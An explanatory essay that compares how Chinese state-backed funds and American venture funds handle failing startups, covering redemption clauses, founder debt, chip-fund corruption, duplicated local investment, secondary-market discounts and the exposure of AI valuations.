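An American fund manager writes off a failed company and moves on to other investments, while a Chinese official who invested state money may have to explain the loss to auditors years later. This difference affects how long investors support a weak company, and it helps explain why many Chinese founders end up owing their investors money.

### Why officials avoid losses

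Shares owned by China's central and local governments are state assets, and the people who manage them have a duty to preserve their value. Since 2016, central rules have held managers of state-owned companies accountable when an investment that broke the rules loses public money, and for major decisions they remain accountable for life. An investment can fail without anyone breaking a rule, but auditors examine it after the failure, when the warning signs are easy to see.

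Suppose a city fund has 10 million yuan to invest. A robotics startup has a one-in-ten chance of returning 200 million and will otherwise return nothing. An established parts maker will almost certainly return 11 million. The startup has the higher expected return, 20 million yuan, but nine times out of ten the official who chose it would have to explain a loss. If the startup succeeded, a private manager could earn a fifth of the profit, while the official could hope for a promotion at most.

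Many officials would choose the parts maker, which fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that state funds prefer older companies. CSET's translators list overly cautious fund managers among the problems that the State Council's 2025 guidelines were meant to fix. Officials could instead back the startup and make its founder promise to return the money.

### What a redemption clause can cost

A redemption clause obliges a startup, its founder or both to buy back an investor's shares if the company misses a target, most often a date for listing on a stock market. Suppose a state fund pays 20 million yuan for a tenth of a chip designer, under a clause that sets interest of 8 percent a year and gives the company five years to list. If the company lists on time and its value rises, the fund keeps its shares and the gain. If it misses the deadline, the fund can demand 29.4 million yuan with compound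 interest (20 million × 1.08⁵), or 28 million with simple interest.

The company has probably spent the 20 million yuan on engineers and test chips. If the founder has unlimited personal liability, the fund can claim the founder's savings and home. Unpaid interest would add about 2.4 million yuan to the debt in the sixth year, far more than most founders earn in a year.

Other investors may then demand repayment too. If a second fund invested 50 million yuan on the same terms two years after the first, it is owed 63 million by the time the first fund's deadline passes. Together, the two funds are owed 92 million. The second fund's own deadline is still two years away, but some contracts let an investor demand repayment as soon as another one does.

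The clause works like a loan when the company does badly and like shares when it does well. Founder liability lets the investor seize the founder's assets, but these usually aren't worth much.

The terms in this example are typical. Han Kun's *汉坤2025年度VC/PE项目数据分析报告* (2026) covers about 250 deals the law firm handled in 2025. The interest rate averaged 8.03 percent in deals with simple interest and 8.33 percent in deals with compound interest, and most listing deadlines were at least three years away. Of the deals with a redemption clause, 83 percent let investors redeem if the company failed to list in time, and 34 percent let them redeem if another investor did.

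About 80 percent of the deals had a redemption clause, the lowest share in nine years. Han Kun attributes the decline to early investors who leave the clause to later rounds, warier founders, and more deals with companies based in the United States, where investors rarely use it. However, founders who accept the clause are carrying more of the risk. The company alone was liable in only 17 percent of the deals with a clause, a clear fall from earlier years. One reason is that a Chinese limited company must follow a complicated procedure to buy back its own shares, so investors want somebody else who can pay.

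The China chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Venture Capital 2026* (2026), by the law firm Zhong Lun, gives a higher figure. It reports redemption clauses in more than 90 percent of deals and personal liability for founders in about two thirds of those. Private funds use the clause too, so officials' fear of losses can explain only part of its popularity. Investors with state links took part in nearly 40 percent of Han Kun's deals.

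### Winning in court without getting paid

While listings were easy, investors rarely needed the clause. One founder in Slashdot's *Chinese Venture Capitalists Force Failed Founders On To Debtor Blacklist* recalled investors promising verbally that they would never enforce it. After the securities regulator slowed new listings in August 2023, thousands of companies were likely to miss their deadlines. Caixin's *China’s PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024) cites an estimate by the Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners that about 14,000 companies faced difficult exits.

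Lifeng also studied hundreds of court decisions. Judges supported the investors in more than 82 percent of the disputes, but only 4.62 percent of cases ended in full repayment at the enforcement stage, when the court tries to collect the money. That figure understates how much investors recover, because founders who can pay may settle before enforcement and others pay in part. Still, industry insiders estimate that fewer than one in five companies can meet their obligations after losing in court.

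State investors still sue when investments fail. Shenzhen Capital Group is owned mainly by the local government and now manages one of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund's three regional funds. From the start of 2023 to September 2024, it published at least 41 requests for lawyers, 35 of which concerned buybacks. One involved a company it had invested in in 2011. The notices disappeared from the city's procurement website after they attracted public attention, according to Caixin's *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market* (2024).

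The 35 cases are a small part of Shenzhen Capital's portfolio of 1,825 investments. But suing can be worthwhile for a state investor even if it recovers nothing, because the manager can show auditors that it tried to protect state assets. Private managers feel similar pressure from their limited partners. When one investor sues, the others have reason to act quickly, because the last to do so may recover nothing. Wang Shu, head of legal affairs at the investment firm Beijing Redbud Capital, told Caixin that this rush can bring a company down, and compared investors' reliance on the clause to heroin addiction.

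### What failure costs the founder

According to Zhong Lun, founders who can't pay risk losing their assets, being unable to travel freely and appearing on a national credit blacklist. They may also be unable to start another company. China has no national personal bankruptcy law, though Shenzhen has had local rules since 2021, so founders can owe the debt for the rest of their lives. People who have built one startup often know a lot about building the next, and some of what they learned from failing is lost if they can't try again.

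In December 2025 a judge of China's Supreme People's Court said publicly that if a contract sets no time limit, an investor entitled to demand money after a missed target should generally do so within six months or lose the right. The rule would free founders from old claims, but it could also push investors to demand money at once from a company they might otherwise have given another year. The judge's statement isn't binding, and a Beijing court declined to follow the six-month rule in 2025.

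Caixin's *Why China’s Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) reports that industry guidance now urges funds to use buyback clauses in a "reasonable" way. Founders have also learned to negotiate a cap on their personal liability, commonly the value of their own shares in the company. With that cap, the founder of the failed chip designer would lose the company but keep the family home.

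### Rules that tolerate losses

Article 16 of the State Council's January 2025 guidelines tells governments to accept normal investment risks and to judge a fund over its whole life, not simply by the profit or loss of one project or one year. The guidelines also encourage governments to exempt people from liability if they followed the rules and did their work carefully. The manager of a fund with six failures and one huge success would be judged on the good overall result, instead of having to defend six losses as under the old approach.

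Some local governments have specified how much they are willing to lose. Chengdu's high-tech zone set loss limits ranging from 80 percent for seed funds to 30 percent for funds that buy mature companies. The Guangzhou Development District accepts a total loss on a single seed or angel investment.

These rules remove some of the fear, but officials still have to prove they were careful, and auditors may disagree about what that required. Most officials will also have moved to another post long before a fund's final result is known. The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, for instance, will last 20 years, so an official up for promotion in three years can point to a new factory but not to the fund's eventual profit.

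The evidence that practice has changed is weak. In 2025, the first year of the guidelines, redemption clauses became less common and average simple interest fell slightly. But both trends had started earlier, and founders' liability increased. The national working rules ban disguising loans as shares. Dagong describes that ban as aimed at local governments' hidden debts, not founders' debts, so it may not cover redemption clauses.

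Isabelle Zhang found that many of these exemptions cover only favoured industries, so a manager who loses 10 million yuan on AI may be safer than one who loses 5 million on restaurant software.

### Corruption and collapse in the chip industry

China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, shows a different danger of state investment. Private companies' shares have no market price, so the people who decide what a fund pays can favour friends or take bribes with little risk that outsiders will notice. The Big Fund's first round came to 138.7 billion yuan, with 67 percent going to chip manufacturing and 17 percent to design, according to TechNode's *China’s semiconductor Big Fund executive Ding Wenwu reportedly under investigation* (2022).

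In the summer of 2022, investigators began looking into the people running the fund, including Ding Wenwu, its former president, and Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital, which manages its money. South China Morning Post's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe* reported that at least five people connected to the fund had come under investigation within a month. The Communist Party later expelled Lu over bribery.

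Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that grew out of Tsinghua University, received the most severe sentence. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve (Qin, 2025, *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*). Courts usually commute such sentences to life in prison. He was convicted of embezzlement, illegally enriching friends and relatives, and harming a listed company. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) links the case to the investigations around the Big Fund. Unigroup had defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and new investors took it over for 60 billion yuan in 2022.

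Projects could also fail for lack of basic checks. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, started in 2017, backed by a district government in Wuhan, with a plan to invest 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) in advanced chip plants. It hired a former research chief of TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. But the private shareholder that owned 90 percent of HSMC had reportedly paid none of the 1.8 billion yuan it promised, while the district's investment company had paid its 200 million in full. In 2020 the district warned that the project was running out of money after, by its count, about 15 billion yuan had been invested. The city took over, and HSMC dismissed its staff in 2021 without having produced a chip.

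The Chinese government kept investing despite the scandals and failures. In May 2024 it launched the chip fund's third phase with 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two phases combined. Fortune (2024) suggests that the successes of some Chinese chip firms and tighter American restrictions encouraged Beijing to continue.

The fund has also been selling shares. China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026) lists its reductions since February, including up to 2 percent of Anlogic, a chip designer in which it held 5.73 percent. Anlogic lost at least 230 million yuan in 2025. China Policy interprets the sales as a sign that companies must now survive on their own. The sales are weak evidence of that, because the fund's first phase has reached the stage when any fund sells its holdings. Selling a listed company's shares also passes the risk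 of further losses to other investors without closing the company.

### When many cities back the same industry

Suppose China needs ten factories for a new kind of chip, and 30 cities each pay for one. The factories run at a third of their capacity, and prices fall until most factories lose money. Closing 20 would solve the problem, but each city would rather the closures happened elsewhere. If a city's factory loses 100 million yuan a year but brings in 150 million in wages and taxes, the city gains by keeping it open. If it closed the factory, the other 29 cities would benefit from the higher prices.

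A private investor in the same factory would count only the 100 million yuan loss and stop paying. Economists call the city's behaviour a soft budget constraint, in which a company keeps spending because it expects a rescue. Cities also delay recognising losses by keeping a company in business, since its shares still have some value in the government's accounts.

The electric car maker Neta had factories and state investors in three cities, Tongxiang, Yichun and Nanning. It entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025, after sales collapsed in a crowded market. Chip makers, data centres and robot manufacturers can fail in the same way. AI model developers are less exposed because their main cost is computing, which they can stop renting.

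Officials know about the problem. 杨 quotes He Jie, a member of China's top political advisory body, as saying that government funds' investments overlap heavily and raise too little outside money. The 2025 guidelines tell the national planning ministry to check how much of an industry's capacity is in use before steering local funds. But the ministry doesn't compensate cities for the jobs they lose by following its advice.

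Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimated in *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that China's cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured industries together cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. That is more than 5 trillion yuan, which exceeds the 4.5 trillion that all government investment funds managed in mid-2024. They also estimated that the policies lowered the country's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 1.2 percent. That amounts to over 1.5 trillion yuan of lost output a year, because the policies put too many workers and machines in the wrong places.

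In NewsDay's *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, the same economists say one cause is that local governments compete to subsidise the same national priorities. Their cost estimate excludes share purchases by guidance funds, so it can't show whether those funds waste more or less than subsidies do. It also measures how well the country uses the resources it has today, which leaves out any later benefit from a new industry.

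### How American funds give up on a company

American venture funds usually stop supporting a company by declining to join its next funding round. If nobody else invests, the company sells itself cheaply or closes. The fund's limited partners lose their money, and the manager loses any share of the profit but keeps the yearly fee.

An American founder whose startup fails normally owes investors nothing. American investors protect themselves mainly through a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back from a sale before the founders receive anything. Most Chinese deals include this right too. If a company that raised 20 million is sold for 15 million, investors in either country can take all 15 million. The American founder gets nothing but can start another company, while a Chinese founder with the uncapped redemption clause from the earlier example would still owe about 14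 million.

American funds can be slow to admit losses. A manager who wants to raise a new fund has reason to keep valuing a company at the price of its last round for as long as possible. In 2021 investors paid very high prices for startups, many of which raised more private money instead of going public. NVCA describes these companies as stuck, with few ways to give investors their money back.

Private share sales show how far startup values have fallen. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports PitchBook's figures for Forge, a website where investors trade shares in private companies. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sell at a median discount of 59.1 percent to the price in that round. The median discount is 54.1 percent for companies that last raised in 2022 and 4.7 percent for 2025, and there is none for 2026. At the 59.1 percent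 discount, shares that a fund bought for $10 million in 2021 would sell for about $4.1 million.

Dina concludes that the market is pricing the year of the last round rather than the business. That goes too far, because strong companies could raise money again and leave the 2021 group, so those still in it include many that investors turned down. Buyers also have little information about private companies, so they pay less to be safe. The discounts may still be realistic. Brex, which makes company credit cards and expense software, was valued at $12.3 billion in its 2022 round, and the bank Capital One bought it for $5.2 billion, 58 percent less.

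### If AI valuations fall

The 2021 losses were spread over many kinds of startup, but AI companies have received most of the money since. NVCA warns that disappointing growth or returns in AI could lower prices across the venture market because so much money now depends on it. Even if AI succeeds, a few companies will earn most of the returns, and investors who paid high prices for the others will lose money.

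Suppose a fund holds ten companies, each with a 20 percent chance of success. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If they all depend on whether businesses will pay enough for AI, that chance can approach 80 percent. The average number of successes is the same in both cases, but in the second the fund is much more likely to lose everything, and so are other funds that made the same bet.

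AI companies' valuations could also fall further. The median AI company at Series D or later is valued at $4.25 billion before new investment, compared with $644 million for other companies. If investors valued the AI company like the others, its price would drop by 85 percent. AI companies often grow much faster, which justifies some of the difference as long as that growth continues.

The largest labs' earliest investors would suffer least. If Anthropic's shares fell to half their $83 offer price, Menlo Ventures would still have about ten times what it paid. People who bought shares in the listing would lose about $47 billion. Amazon and Google would lose more than $150 billion on paper. The two companies could survive that, but they also expect Anthropic to spend at least $231 billion on their services. If Anthropic couldn't pay, they would have data centres without their main customer.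 Lenders to smaller computing firms such as CoreWeave could also lose money if those firms' customers couldn't pay.

Some of the loss would reach people who never chose to invest in AI. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan notes in NVCA's report that new rules let stock indexes include newly listed companies sooner. Index funds, which hold many Americans' retirement savings, then have to buy the shares. OpenAI is still private, so a fall in its value would first hit Microsoft and the other companies and funds that own it. Smaller startups would suffer too, since limited partners who had lost money on AI would have less to put into new funds.

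### Waste as the price of industry or discovery

Defenders of the Chinese approach can point to shipbuilding. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, in *China's Industrial Policy*, studied shipyards around the world and found that Chinese support dramatically raised the country's investment and share of the world market, but left the industry fragmented, with many idle yards. A government that wants an industry for strategic reasons may accept that waste. The workers and suppliers remain after weak companies close, and customers benefit from low prices. Despite its scandals, the Big Fund's first round helped finance SMIC, the manufacturer China now depends on for advanced chips.

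In the shipbuilding study, Barwick and colleagues also found that gains in market share could justify subsidies for production and investment, but that subsidies for new entrants were wasteful. Support would have done less damage if the government had favoured more productive firms and spent more in bad years than in good ones. Thirty cities that each start a chip company are subsidising new entrants. But backing a small startup costs far less than opening a shipyard, so the finding applies more strongly to city-funded factories than to seed investments.

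Defenders of the American approach argue that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so investors must accept some write-offs to find out. A failed company's engineers take what they learned to other firms, and its founder may do better the second time. Investors also stop funding a failing company sooner when they have no local jobs to protect. But they learn little from funding several companies to test the same idea at the same time. The argument therefore applies better to the thousands of American startups that raise small first rounds than to the five companies that took most of the money in early 2026.
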